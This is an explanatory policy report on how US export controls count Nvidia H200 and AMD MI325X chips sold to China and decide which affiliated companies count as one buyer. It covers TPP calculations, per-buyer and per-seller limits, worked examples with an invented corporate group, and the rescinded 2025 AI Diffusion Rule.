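# Counting AI chip exports across affiliated companies, and deciding who is the same buyer

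## How chips are counted and what can make two companies one buyer

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. BIS restricts some buyers by name and others by place. The named buyers are on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. To restrict buyers by place, BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. The most important group here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS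 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. The chip rules name Macau separately, in addition to Country Group D:5.

Export controls can limit how many chips each buyer may receive. In March 2026 US officials were considering a limit of 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips for each Chinese company, with comparable AMD chips counting toward the same total, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Such a limit works only if somebody adds up what a company buys from every vendor, including through subsidiaries, cloud providers and resellers. This aggregation needs a rule for when two companies are the same buyer. Without one, a company that has reached its limit can register a second company and buy up to the limit again. Chinese companies have already used subsidiaries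 to get around a different kind of control, which restricts where chips may go. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) refers to credible public reporting that they bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries the controls did not then cover.

### Total processing performance

A limit can count chips, or it can count computing power. The US measure of computing power is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines for a single chip as

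TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for one kind of calculation: multiply two numbers and add a third. AI models consist largely of such calculations. The 2 is there because chipmakers by convention count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Their datasheets usually include it already, so in practice one takes the advertised number of operations per second and multiplies by the bit length, which is the length of the longer of the two numbers going into the multiplication. Chips get through short numbers faster than long ones, and the bit length roughly evens this out.

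Two more instructions matter for the result. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP is the one that counts. And for a chip that can process both dense and sparse matrices, only the dense rate counts. (A sparse matrix contains many zeros, which suitable hardware can skip, so the advertised speed goes up.)

For the H200, Nvidia (2023) lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with a footnote saying that the figure assumes sparsity. The dense rate is half of that, 1,979 trillion, and

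1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

At 16 bits the dense rate halves again while the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same. The chip's 64-bit mode runs at 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 4,288, which isn't used because the instruction is to take the highest value. Overlooking the footnote would give 31,664 and wrongly put the H200 over the limit for case-by-case review. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell chips to China case by case only if the chip's TPP is below 21,000. The H200 is below that limit, as is AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900. Both are far above 4,800, the level at which TPP alone brings a chip under the strictest heading of the controls.

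Counting chips and counting TPP can give noticeably different limits. A company that bought 75,000 MI325Xs would hold about 1.57 billion TPP, almost a third more than the 1.19 billion it would hold with the same number of H200s. The name H200 also covers two products. The NVL version, which fits into air-cooled servers, has an advertised 8-bit rate of 3,341 trillion operations per second on Nvidia's product page, which corresponds to a TPP of about 13,400. TPP measures only arithmetic, so the H200 has the same TPP as the older H100, although Nvidia advertises that the H200 runs some language models up to twice as fast because its memory is larger and faster.

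Adding up chip performance within one licence application is easy. Under the export regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, applicants add the TPP of each chip and enter the total on the form. Combining that total with the one on a sister company's form is a separate and harder step.

### What a limit can attach to

An exporter can satisfy a per-shipment limit by splitting a large order into more shipments. Applying the limit doesn't require anyone to check which companies the buyer is affiliated with.

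A per-seller limit caps how much one vendor may export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an applicant to show that the TPP it exports to China and Macau in a given chip is at most half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States in the same chip. The calculation is the same whether one Chinese company buys all the exported chips or fifty companies share them.

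Limits per country work similarly. Under the January 2025 framework, since rescinded, BIS gave countries allocations of TPP and counted licensed exports against them. Applying these limits requires knowing where the chips are going, but not whether the buyers are affiliated, because licensed exports to all companies in a country count against the same allocation.

When BIS sets a limit per site, it has to decide when separate buildings count as one site, much as it has to decide when separate companies count as one buyer. The November 2026 rule that Morrison Foerster describes requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. An operator could stay under the threshold by spreading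 the chips over several buildings, so the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as one whole.

A limit per buyer also requires deciding which companies count as one buyer. The rescinded framework had such a limit too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H200s, to "a single ultimate consignee" without a licence.

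One reason to limit chips per buyer, even when there is already a limit for the whole country, is to prevent too many from being concentrated in one place. Hawkins and King report in *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer* that US officials had set an upper bound of a million H200s for China as a whole, but that a million chips clustered together would still make one of the world's largest supercomputers. If concentration is the worry, companies belong together when a single management could use their chips for a single project. Shareholdings are evidence of this, but they don't settle it.

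### The parties to an export

Export documents split the "buyer" into several roles, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines in its licensing regulations. The applicant is normally the exporter, who has the authority to determine and control the export. The purchaser is the person abroad who has agreed to buy the item. An intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, takes possession as an agent for another party. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad that receives the goods, and the end user is the party abroad that receives and ultimately uses them. In a simple sale, one company is the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user.

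Resellers make this harder because they have no category of their own in these definitions and may have commercial reasons to keep their customers secret. *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023), guidance from the Census Bureau, which collects US export data, describes a foreign buyer who resells goods and refuses to say to whom. The American seller shows due diligence by asking for the end users' names and addresses, but may not get them. Without them, the seller knows how many chips went to the reseller but not how many went to each end user.

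A cloud customer rents computing power over the internet and never receives a chip, so it fits awkwardly into a definition of the end user as someone who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. The January 2026 rule deals with this by adding a category, the remote end user, and requiring applicants to list those with ties to China or seven other places. Renting computing power this way is common. Hawkins and King wrote in March 2026 that Chinese companies could go to other countries to rent advanced Nvidia hardware that they could not buy without US permission.

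The owner, the operator and the user of one chip can therefore be three different firms. An investment company might own the servers, a data centre company might house and run them, and an AI laboratory might rent all of their capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes that different parties may own the data centre, guard it, own the computing equipment, provide its digital security and have access to the computing power. BIS wanted the owner of the computing equipment to apply for the authorisation that the guidance explains, and to name the other parties if it could not vouch for everything itself. Relying on the owner is workable for paperwork but less convincing for a limit meant to prevent concentration, because a laboratory that rents all of the capacity has the full benefit of the chips without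 owning any.

So a limit per buyer requires choosing which role to count and which companies in that role to add together.

### Five tests of sameness

The simplest way to decide who is the same buyer is the legal entity test, which treats each registered company as one buyer. Export paperwork has long worked this way. An older text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* waived a form when the applicant and the consignee were the same person, but not when they were a parent and its subsidiary, because those are separate entities. The test catches repeat orders by one company from several vendors, but it misses every purchase made through another company, even a close affiliate.

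An ownership test treats companies as connected when one holds a stated share of another, usually 50 percent, as in the 50 percent rule of US sanctions law. It covers ordinary subsidiaries, which outsiders can often find in company registers, but misses a company that someone controls with a 49 percent stake or no stake at all.

A control test treats two companies as one buyer if one can direct the other, regardless of how many shares it holds. That power may come from a management contract, for instance, or from a right to appoint most of the directors. The test catches companies controlled through a minority stake, but it misses control based on private understandings that outsiders can't see. It also leaves more room for dispute than a test based on share ownership, because two lawyers can read the same contract in good faith and disagree about who is in charge.

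In its chip rules, BIS relies most on the headquarters test, which classes a company by the country where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a law firm's note on BIS guidance of May 2026, explains that the licence requirement based on this test has applied since November 2023 and covers companies located outside China. The test covers foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese parent, but not firms abroad that serve Chinese customers and have no Chinese parent. Unlike the other four tests, it sorts companies by nationality and doesn't join them, so two rival firms in Shanghai both count as Chinese but are not one buyer. An aggregation rule based on this test would have to add together all the companies that share an ultimate parent, and specify how large a stake in another company, or how much power over it, makes a company a parent.

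Last, a rule can treat companies as one buyer if they act together, for example by pooling their chips, coordinating their orders or buying on one another's behalf. This test catches a reseller that cooperates with a customer it has no corporate tie to, but it misses coordination that leaves no trace. It can also wrongly catch an independent dealer with one big customer, because the dealer's sales records look just like those of a front. The rule on linked data centres applies the same idea to buildings, based on how they work together.

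One rule can combine these tests. The January 2026 rule uses the headquarters test for buyers. For the American laboratories that must check the chips before export, it adds a control test (no Chinese company may control the laboratory) and bans them from holding any ownership or financial stake in a party to the sale.

### One group under each test

An invented group of companies illustrates the differences. P, a parent company in Shanghai, owns all of A, a Shanghai cloud company that buys 30,000 H200s. A owns 60 percent of B, a data centre firm in Malaysia that buys 20,000. P owns only 40 percent of C, an AI laboratory in Shenzhen that buys 40,000, but runs it under a contract. P owns no shares in D, a reseller in Singapore that buys 10,000, but D sells only to the group.

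Suppose the limit is 75,000 chips for each buyer.

| Test | Companies counted together | Largest total | Over 75,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | None | 40,000 (C alone) | No |
| Majority ownership | A and B | 50,000 | No |
| Control | A, B and C | 90,000 | Yes |
| Control, plus acting together | A, B, C and D | 100,000 | Yes |

The purchases are the same in every row. The group exceeds the limit only when C is included, and C is included only if the contract counts. Under a test based on ownership alone, P would therefore have good reason to keep its stake in C at 40 percent and rely on a contract instead. The result also depends on the size of the limit. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that actual US licences allow up to 100,000 chips for each company. Even the longest list of companies in the table would fall just within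 that limit.

The table has no row for the headquarters test because the test doesn't produce a total for a buyer. It classes A and C as Chinese because their own headquarters are in China, and B because its parent, P, is based there. It doesn't class D as Chinese, because D has its headquarters in Singapore and no parent in China.

D's chips could also be counted twice. If D resells its 10,000 chips to C, C ends up with 50,000. An official who counted both D's purchases and C's holdings would then get a group total of 110,000, when the group has only 100,000. The official has to use the same measure, either purchases or holdings, for every company.

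Counting chips by who uses them gives another answer. Suppose D sells its stock to C, and A, a cloud company, rents all its capacity to C. The laboratory, C, can then use 80,000 chips: 40,000 it bought itself, 10,000 from D and 30,000 in A's data centres. That puts C over the limit even if no two companies are counted as one buyer.

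## Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X sales to China: limits per seller and per buyer

The 75,000-chip limit for each Chinese company was in addition to the published January 2026 rule, which limits how much each vendor may export.

### The January 2026 rule

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell chips as powerful as the H200 to China under a presumption of denial. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could receive the H200 and similar chips, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The new rule, which took effect on 15 January 2026, allows case-by-case review for chips that were already on sale in the United States and that fall below both the TPP limit of 21,000 and a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second on total DRAM bandwidth,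 the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. The makers list bandwidths of 4,800 gigabytes per second for the H200 and 6,000 for the MI325X, so both qualify. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits.

This route covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. Shipments that go there from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. In the example group, B, the Malaysian data centre firm, therefore can't use the route, and neither can D, which would have to send its chips on from Singapore. A and C could still apply for a combined 70,000 chips.

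An applicant must make nine certifications. Several require that exports not delay US customers' orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. Others concern the buyer. The applicant must describe the ultimate consignee's physical security and its procedures for checking its own customers, and confirm that the chips are not for a military end user. If the consignee rents out computing power, the applicant must also list the remote end users with ties to China or the seven other places, and verify that the consignee will not pass on model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to anyone not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

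None of the nine certifications covers who owns the buyer, which other companies it controls or what it has bought from another vendor. The applicant may have to identify a remote user's ultimate parent, but only to establish where that parent is headquartered. Two remote users with the same parent appear as two entries. BIS can ask for more information in a particular case or attach conditions to a licence, and it would have to use these powers to set a limit per buyer.

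### Half of US volume

For a given chip, the limit tied to US sales can be written as

N(China) × TPP ≤ 0.5 × N(US) × TPP,

where N(China) is the number exported to China and Macau, and N(US) is the number shipped to US customers for use in the United States, from the first commercial shipment to the date of the application. The TPP is the same on both sides and cancels out. That is why it makes no difference that the rule's introduction expresses the limit in product shipped and its binding text in aggregate TPP. A vendor that has shipped a million H200s at home has shipped about 15.8 billion TPP and may export 7.9 billion, which is 500,000 H200s.

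The binding text identifies a product by five specifications, including TPP, memory bandwidth and peak power. Under that wording, the slower NVL version of the H200 would have its own limit, calculated from its own US sales. A chip designed only for China would have a limit of zero because it would have no US sales.

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, estimates that the rule would allow sales of about 890,000 chips to China, assuming US customers bought a little under two million H200s and MI325Xs in 2025. That figure is the sum of separate limits for Nvidia and AMD, and Nvidia can't use any share that AMD leaves unused. The limits also grow with US sales, so for every 200,000 more H200s that Nvidia ships in the US, a later application can cover 100,000 more for China.

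If A and C together buy 70,000 H200s, N(China) rises by 70,000 whether or not P controls both, so the rule doesn't have to define the buyer. The vendor needs to know which country each chip went to and, for its American sales, whether the customer uses the chips in the United States.

The binding text doesn't specify whose exports go into the sum, so if each distributor obtained its own licence for the same chip, officials would have to decide whether to add the distributors' exports to Nvidia's. But at least one large distributor, the computer maker Lenovo, says it is one of several companies approved to sell the H200 in China under Nvidia's licence (Quartz, 2026).

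### The limit of 75,000 chips per company

Chinese demand was far larger than either limit. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites reports that Chinese customers had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. A few very large companies accounted for most of the applications. In December 2025 Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), which describes licensing records that a US House committee later made public.

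Hawkins and King reported that the limit officials were discussing in March, 75,000 chips per company, was less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had each privately told Nvidia they wanted. 75,000 chips would be enough for a mid-size data centre drawing about 100 megawatts, a tenth of the size of the sites OpenAI was planning. The limit would also have made it hard to reach the upper bound of a million chips for the whole country, since at least 14 companies would have had to buy their full allowance.

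Officials were also deciding where Chinese companies could use the chips. Hawkins and King found that most of the applications were for use outside China, including one from Alibaba for data centres in Malaysia. The administration ruled out such use, so a company like B matters less to the count than it would have if these applications had succeeded.

The licences then seem to have included the limit. In May, Quartz reported, citing Reuters, that US licensing terms capped purchases at 75,000 chips for each approved company. About ten companies had approval then, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com, and they could buy directly from Nvidia or through Lenovo or Foxconn. But TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times, gives a higher limit of 100,000 H200s per company,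 as does James.

The House records don't show which number is right. They list approvals of 75,000 chips for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, all of which fit a limit of 75,000. But Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that they also list 150,000 for "Tencent and its subsidiaries", exactly twice 75,000. Officials may have applied the limit to two Tencent companies separately, which would mean that BIS was using the legal entity test and that a group could raise its allowance just by applying through another subsidiary. Or they may have applied it to Nvidia's chips and AMD's separately, which would mean that BIS had dropped the plan to count AMD's chips towards the same total. Two licences might also cover the same intended purchase by different routes, or BIS might have made an exception.

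### Licences and shipments up to December 2026

In February 2026 the US government gave Nvidia a licence to sell what the company called small amounts of H200s to specific customers in China, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. By 11 May, BIS had approved 21 applications for a total of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs, about a quarter of the 3,444,160 that vendors had applied to sell. The latter figure may overstate demand, since two sellers hoping to supply the same customer could each have applied.

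The approvals come close to the 890,000 chips that IAPS estimated under the 50 percent limit. This may be a coincidence, as officials also had their own upper bound of a million in mind. The four companies named above account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. At 75,000 chips each, it would take at least twelve buyers to reach the total.

Few of these chips had shipped by the summer. The House records mark the approved licences as "Approved, not shipped". In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The Chinese government was the main obstacle. It wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve each server order. In August,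 ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each.

Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that, as of November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping any, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, which is consistent with eight or nine companies receiving 10,000 each. The $2.4 billion can't have paid for the 600,000 in Hong Kong, because that would be only $4,000 a chip.

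That stock shows why an official has to say exactly when a chip starts to count. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip stored there already counts as exported under the 50 percent limit. It counts against a buyer's 75,000 only once the buyer has bought it, and most of the stock seems to have been unsold. According to TechRepublic, Beijing has told companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips in Hong Kong, where engineers on the mainland can use them remotely. An allowance based on deliveries to the mainland would miss those chips.

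No buyer is known to have received anything close to 75,000 chips. Beijing's rationing kept deliveries in 2026 much lower, so they are little evidence of how well the American limit would work.

### Adding AMD chips to Nvidia chips

Counting one MI325X the same as one H200, as officials proposed in March 2026, is easy to administer but favours buyers who choose the chip with the higher TPP. The table compares that method with a limit set at the TPP of 75,000 H200s:

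| Order | Chips | TPP (billions) | Against 75,000 chips | Against 1.19 billion TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200s only | 75,000 | 1.19 | At the limit | At the limit |
| 40,000 H200s and 35,000 MI325Xs | 75,000 | 1.36 | At the limit | 15 percent over |
| MI325Xs only | 75,000 | 1.57 | At the limit | 32 percent over |
| MI325Xs only | 56,800 | 1.19 | Under the limit | At the limit |

A limit in TPP works better for several vendors because it would also apply to future chips without officials having to decide which ones are "comparable". TPP is still only a rough measure of what a buyer gains. The MI325X has more and faster memory than the H200, which helps most when a company is running a finished model for its users. Nvidia's software and the links between its chips are an advantage in training, and a buyer may get less of the MI325X's theoretical speed in practice. These differences don't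 fully cancel out, but I don't expect them to justify a separate formula for every use.

Alibaba had approval for 75,000 chips long before any company had received that many. If AMD then applies to sell Alibaba 20,000 MI325Xs, BIS has to decide whether the unused approval counts toward Alibaba's limit. Counting approvals is safer, but one vendor's unfilled licence can then block another's sale. Counting deliveries avoids this, but someone must then keep a running total across vendors that don't see each other's sales.

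### Where a Chinese technology group ends

Some licences already name units of larger groups. Reuters' *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidias H200 chips documents show* reported in July that the United States had cleared ZTE Kangxun, a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, to buy H200s, and a subsidiary of the cloud company Kingsoft to use AMD chips. These units are easy to assign to a parent. It is harder to decide which companies belong to the big internet groups, because these groups hold large minority stakes in some companies and control others in which they hold no shares.

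Alibaba reports a 33 percent stake in Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, in its annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Alibaba doesn't consolidate Ant, meaning it doesn't add Ant's revenue and assets to its own as it would for a subsidiary. Ant develops its own AI models, so it has its own use for chips. Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma controlled a majority of Ant's votes until a change in voting arrangements that Ant announced in January 2023, while Alibaba's stake stayed the same.

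Investments in AI laboratories raise the same difficulty. Alibaba's report for the year to March 2024 shows that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36 percent of Moonshot AI, the Beijing laboratory that makes the Kimi models. Later funding rounds may have reduced that share. Under a 50 percent ownership test, Alibaba, Ant and Moonshot are three buyers with a combined allowance of 225,000 chips. A 25 percent threshold would have made them one buyer in 2024, even if Alibaba had no say in how Moonshot used its chips. Tencent has also invested in Moonshot, so with a low enough threshold, Moonshot's chips would count against the limits of both Alibaba and Tencent, which compete with it.

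An ownership test makes the opposite error with variable interest entities (VIEs), which it misses because a group controls them through contracts instead of shares. China restricts foreign ownership of many internet and telecoms businesses. Alibaba's top company is registered in the Cayman Islands and has many foreign shareholders, so it can't simply own the Chinese companies that hold the restricted operating licences. According to its annual reports, Chinese citizens hold the shares in the VIE, mostly through partnerships. A subsidiary that Alibaba owns lends these shareholders the capital, and in return they pledge their shares to it, hand over their voting rights and give it an option to buy them out. The VIE also pays the subsidiary service fees, which pass most of the profit to Alibaba.

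The partnerships legally own the VIE, so a 50 percent test based on shares would treat it as a separate buyer. This matters for AI chips because the restrictions cover much of the cloud business, and a VIE may well be the company that operates the data centre. Alibaba warns investors that the contracts may give it less effective control than ownership would, but they give it enough control to consolidate the VIEs in its accounts. US accounting rules require a company to consolidate a VIE if the company has power over the activities that most affect the VIE's results and a significant share in its profits or losses.

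BIS could use that standard to count together all the companies that one parent consolidates. Auditors will already have examined the contracts, and a listed parent has to describe its main VIEs in its annual report. The standard would leave Ant and Moonshot out of Alibaba's total, which seems right unless there is evidence that Alibaba directs them. It would be harder to apply to ByteDance, which isn't listed and doesn't publish such accounts. BIS would have to request them as a condition of the licence.

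In the example group, C resembles a VIE, except that P holds 40 percent of its shares. Of the group's four possible totals, 90,000 is the easiest to defend. The totals of 40,000 and 50,000 leave out companies that P controls. A regulator can support 90,000 with the share registers for A and B and the management contract for C. To reach 100,000 by treating D as part of the group, it would have to show that D is more than an independent dealer with one customer. It doesn't have to show this if it counts chips against whoever ends up holding them, because chips that D has resold to the group then count towards the group's total, while those still in D's warehouse do not.

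### The case for and against a limit per buyer

A country-wide limit allows one company to take most of the chips. If BIS had approved Nvidia's application for Tencent in full, Tencent would have received 445,000 H200s, about half as many as BIS approved for all of China. IAPS estimates that 280,000 H200s would let the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek match Colossus 2, xAI's large American data centre, as it stood in March 2026. Under a limit of 75,000 per buyer, DeepSeek would need the allowances of four companies to get that many. A limit per buyer is therefore most useful against a single very large training run, provided that the four companies can't secretly pool their chips.

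IAPS argues that verifying end users is nearly impossible once chips are in China, because companies can move them or give others remote access without the exporter's knowledge. It also finds that the Chinese military already seeks out tools built on commercial AI models. If military use is the main worry, the total number of chips in China matters more than how companies divide them up, so a limit per buyer adds little to a limit for the whole country.

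A limit per buyer also treats a cloud company with thousands of customers like a laboratory that uses every chip itself. According to Hawkins and King, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2025 that the company puts its own needs ahead of renting out chips when they are scarce. A tighter limit on Tencent might therefore reduce its smaller customers' computing power first and leave its own model training largely intact.

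A limit for each buyer gives companies a reason to buy through other firms. Inquisitr reports that Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the House committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called suspected "smuggling fronts". Journalists had found empty offices and links to companies under US sanctions. Neither firm replied to requests for comment. The committee said Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Reuters had reported in July that Maginfra had permission to buy H200s. If such a firm is a front, the company behind it gains a second allowance, and share registers may not reveal the connection.

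## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025: quotas for consignees, companies and countries

Public knowledge of the 75,000-chip limit comes from press reports and licensing records. A year earlier, in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published a system of quantity limits with definitions, forms and reporting duties. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, remains the fullest attempt to ration AI chips by quantity, but BIS never enforced it. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the US Congress's audit office. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed most of it.

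The rule required a licence to send the most powerful chips to any country, and sorted countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States or 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips there without a licence or a fixed limit. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Country Group D:5 and Macau. The quotas applied mainly to all other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Singapore.

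| Limit | Amount | In H200s | Whose chips count together | When a chip counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 | One "ultimate consignee" | On receipt |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | One approved company in one country | While installed |
| Country allocation | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | All licensed buyers in the country | When BIS licenses it |
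| Universal validated end user | 7, 25 and 50 percent of the total | No fixed number | A company, its subsidiaries and its parents | When moved or installed abroad |

The quotas for national validated end users are multiples of 15,825 TPP, which is almost exactly the TPP of one H100 or H200. BIS probably started from round numbers of chips (40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and so on) and converted them to TPP.

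### Who counted as one consignee

The low-volume exception let companies buy a small number of chips without a licence, far fewer than it takes to train the most advanced models. BIS applied the annual limit to each buyer's total from all exporters, so a buyer that had received 1,000 H200s from one vendor under the exception could receive only about 700 more from all the others that year.

The exception referred to "a single ultimate consignee", but it combined affiliates. The binding text defines the consignee as "the ultimate parent entity" that ultimately owns the chips, so all the subsidiaries of one parent share a limit of 26.9 million TPP. In the rule's preamble, BIS instead described the ultimate consignee as "the entity that has ownership over the items", which would give a subsidiary that buys chips in its own name its own limit. The binding text prevails over the preamble.

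The reference to the parent looks deliberate, because BIS defined the ultimate consignee differently in the binding text of the separate exception for allied countries, as simply the owner of the items. But other parts of the low-volume exception fit the parent definition badly. BIS excluded any consignee with an ultimate parent in a D:5 country, which would be an odd way to put it if the consignee were always the ultimate parent. It also required the consignee to report when it "actually receives" the last shipment, though the company at the top of a group may never receive a chip. BIS didn't specify how much ownership of a company, or what power over it, makes another company its parent.

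The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for nearly all US chip industry revenue, objected that the new definition of "ultimate consignee" conflicted with the usual one, which is the party abroad that receives the goods. The complaint about the label is fair, but the usual definition would have let a group receive another 1,700 H200s for every subsidiary it registered. BIS could have avoided the conflict by setting the limit "per ultimate parent" and keeping the usual definition of "ultimate consignee".

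An owner headquartered in one of the allied countries could instead count the chips against the allowance of a different company that would operate them. A Japanese leasing firm supplying ten unrelated operators could therefore have bought up to 17,000 H200s a year, if each operator had its full allowance left. But the certificate that buyers had to sign covered only what the consignee had received, so it wouldn't have shown whether an operator had already used its allowance.

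### How an exporter would know that a buyer had reached the limit

Before shipping, an exporter had to obtain this certificate from the consignee. The consignee confirmed that it knew which goods were coming under the exception, agreed not to pass them on to prohibited users or uses, and certified that it hadn't yet received 26.9 million TPP under the exception in that calendar year. The form didn't require a list of affiliates or a running total. According to the preamble, the consignee would also certify that the new shipment wouldn't take it over the limit, but BIS left this out of the form. A consignee that had already received 1,600 H200s could therefore truthfully sign the form for another 1,600, even though the second shipment would take it over the limit.

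Exporters depended on this certificate because BIS had no duty under the exception to tell them when a buyer had reached its limit. Exporters had to send BIS a copy of each certificate within 30 days of shipping and notify it before any shipment of about 200 H200s or more. The consignee had to email BIS once it had received its full allowance. But this information would not have reached a second vendor in time. The certificate covered chips received, not chips on order, so a buyer could have ordered 1,000 H200s from each of three vendors in the same week and signed three true certificates.

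Export filings could have provided a check. The Census Bureau announced a code for shipments under the exception, C75, in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*. BIS could have added up the C75 filings for each recipient, but someone would still have had to match the recipients to their ultimate parents. The notice described the limit as "per end user", which matches neither of the two units BIS used.

BIS also excluded sales through distributors and transfers between companies within a country. The Semiconductor Industry Association thought the purpose was to ensure that exporters knew who the end user was. It replied that a manufacturer normally knows this anyway, because it has to understand the customer's intended use, network and energy needs to supply the right equipment. That is convincing for a cluster of 1,700 chips but less so for a few servers that a dealer sells from stock. Sales through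 distributors would also have made the count less accurate. If a distributor bought 1,700 H200s and sold 170 to each of ten customers, the chips would have counted against the distributor, and each customer could still have bought a full allowance directly.

### The example group under the low-volume exception

No company in the example group could have used the exception to supply the group. A and C are in China. B is in Malaysia, an eligible country, but its ultimate parent, P, is in Shanghai. D has no Chinese parent, but it is a reseller, and it would have needed a licence to pass the chips on to A, B or C.

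D could perhaps have bought 1,700 H200s to keep. It might then have rented them to C, subject to BIS's other controls on end uses, because the certificate, unlike the one for allied countries, contained no promise about renting out computing power.

Because BIS excluded Chinese groups altogether, it didn't have to add up their purchases. The addition matters if P, A and C are in India instead, while B and D stay where they are:

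| Company | P in China | P in India, preamble's definition | P in India, binding definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,700 | 1,700, shared with B |
| B | 0 | 1,700 | Shares A's 1,700 |
| C | 0 | 1,700 | Shares A's 1,700 if P is its ultimate parent, otherwise 1,700 |
| D, as a reseller | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group total | 0 | 5,100 | 1,700 or 3,400 |

The rule gave no way to decide whether P's contract to run C makes P C's parent. Even the highest total is a small part of the 100,000 chips the group wants, so the group would have needed licences or validated status for the rest.

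### National validated end users

A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so exporters can ship to it without a licence for each sale. BIS opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule split it into a national and a universal version.

The national version was for companies outside D:5 countries and Macau, and a company needed a separate authorisation for each country where it wanted to operate. Its quota in each country rose in steps, from the equivalent of 40,000 H200s in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these amounts to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. The quotas limited how many chips a company had installed at one time, so it could replace chips that broke or that it sold. The allowance under the low-volume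 exception, by contrast, reset every January, and the exception did not cap the total a buyer could accumulate over several years.

A company authorised in ten countries had ten quotas, which together would have come to 3.2 million H200s by 2027. Separate quotas for each country make sense if the worry is a single very large cluster, but they only weakly limit a company's total computing power.

BIS also did not state that two sister companies in the same country had to share a quota. It could have spotted such a pair, because every validated end user had to report its chips twice a year for itself and all its parents and subsidiaries. It also reviewed each applicant and could have rejected the second one. Whether a group could double its quota therefore depended on the judgement of officials.

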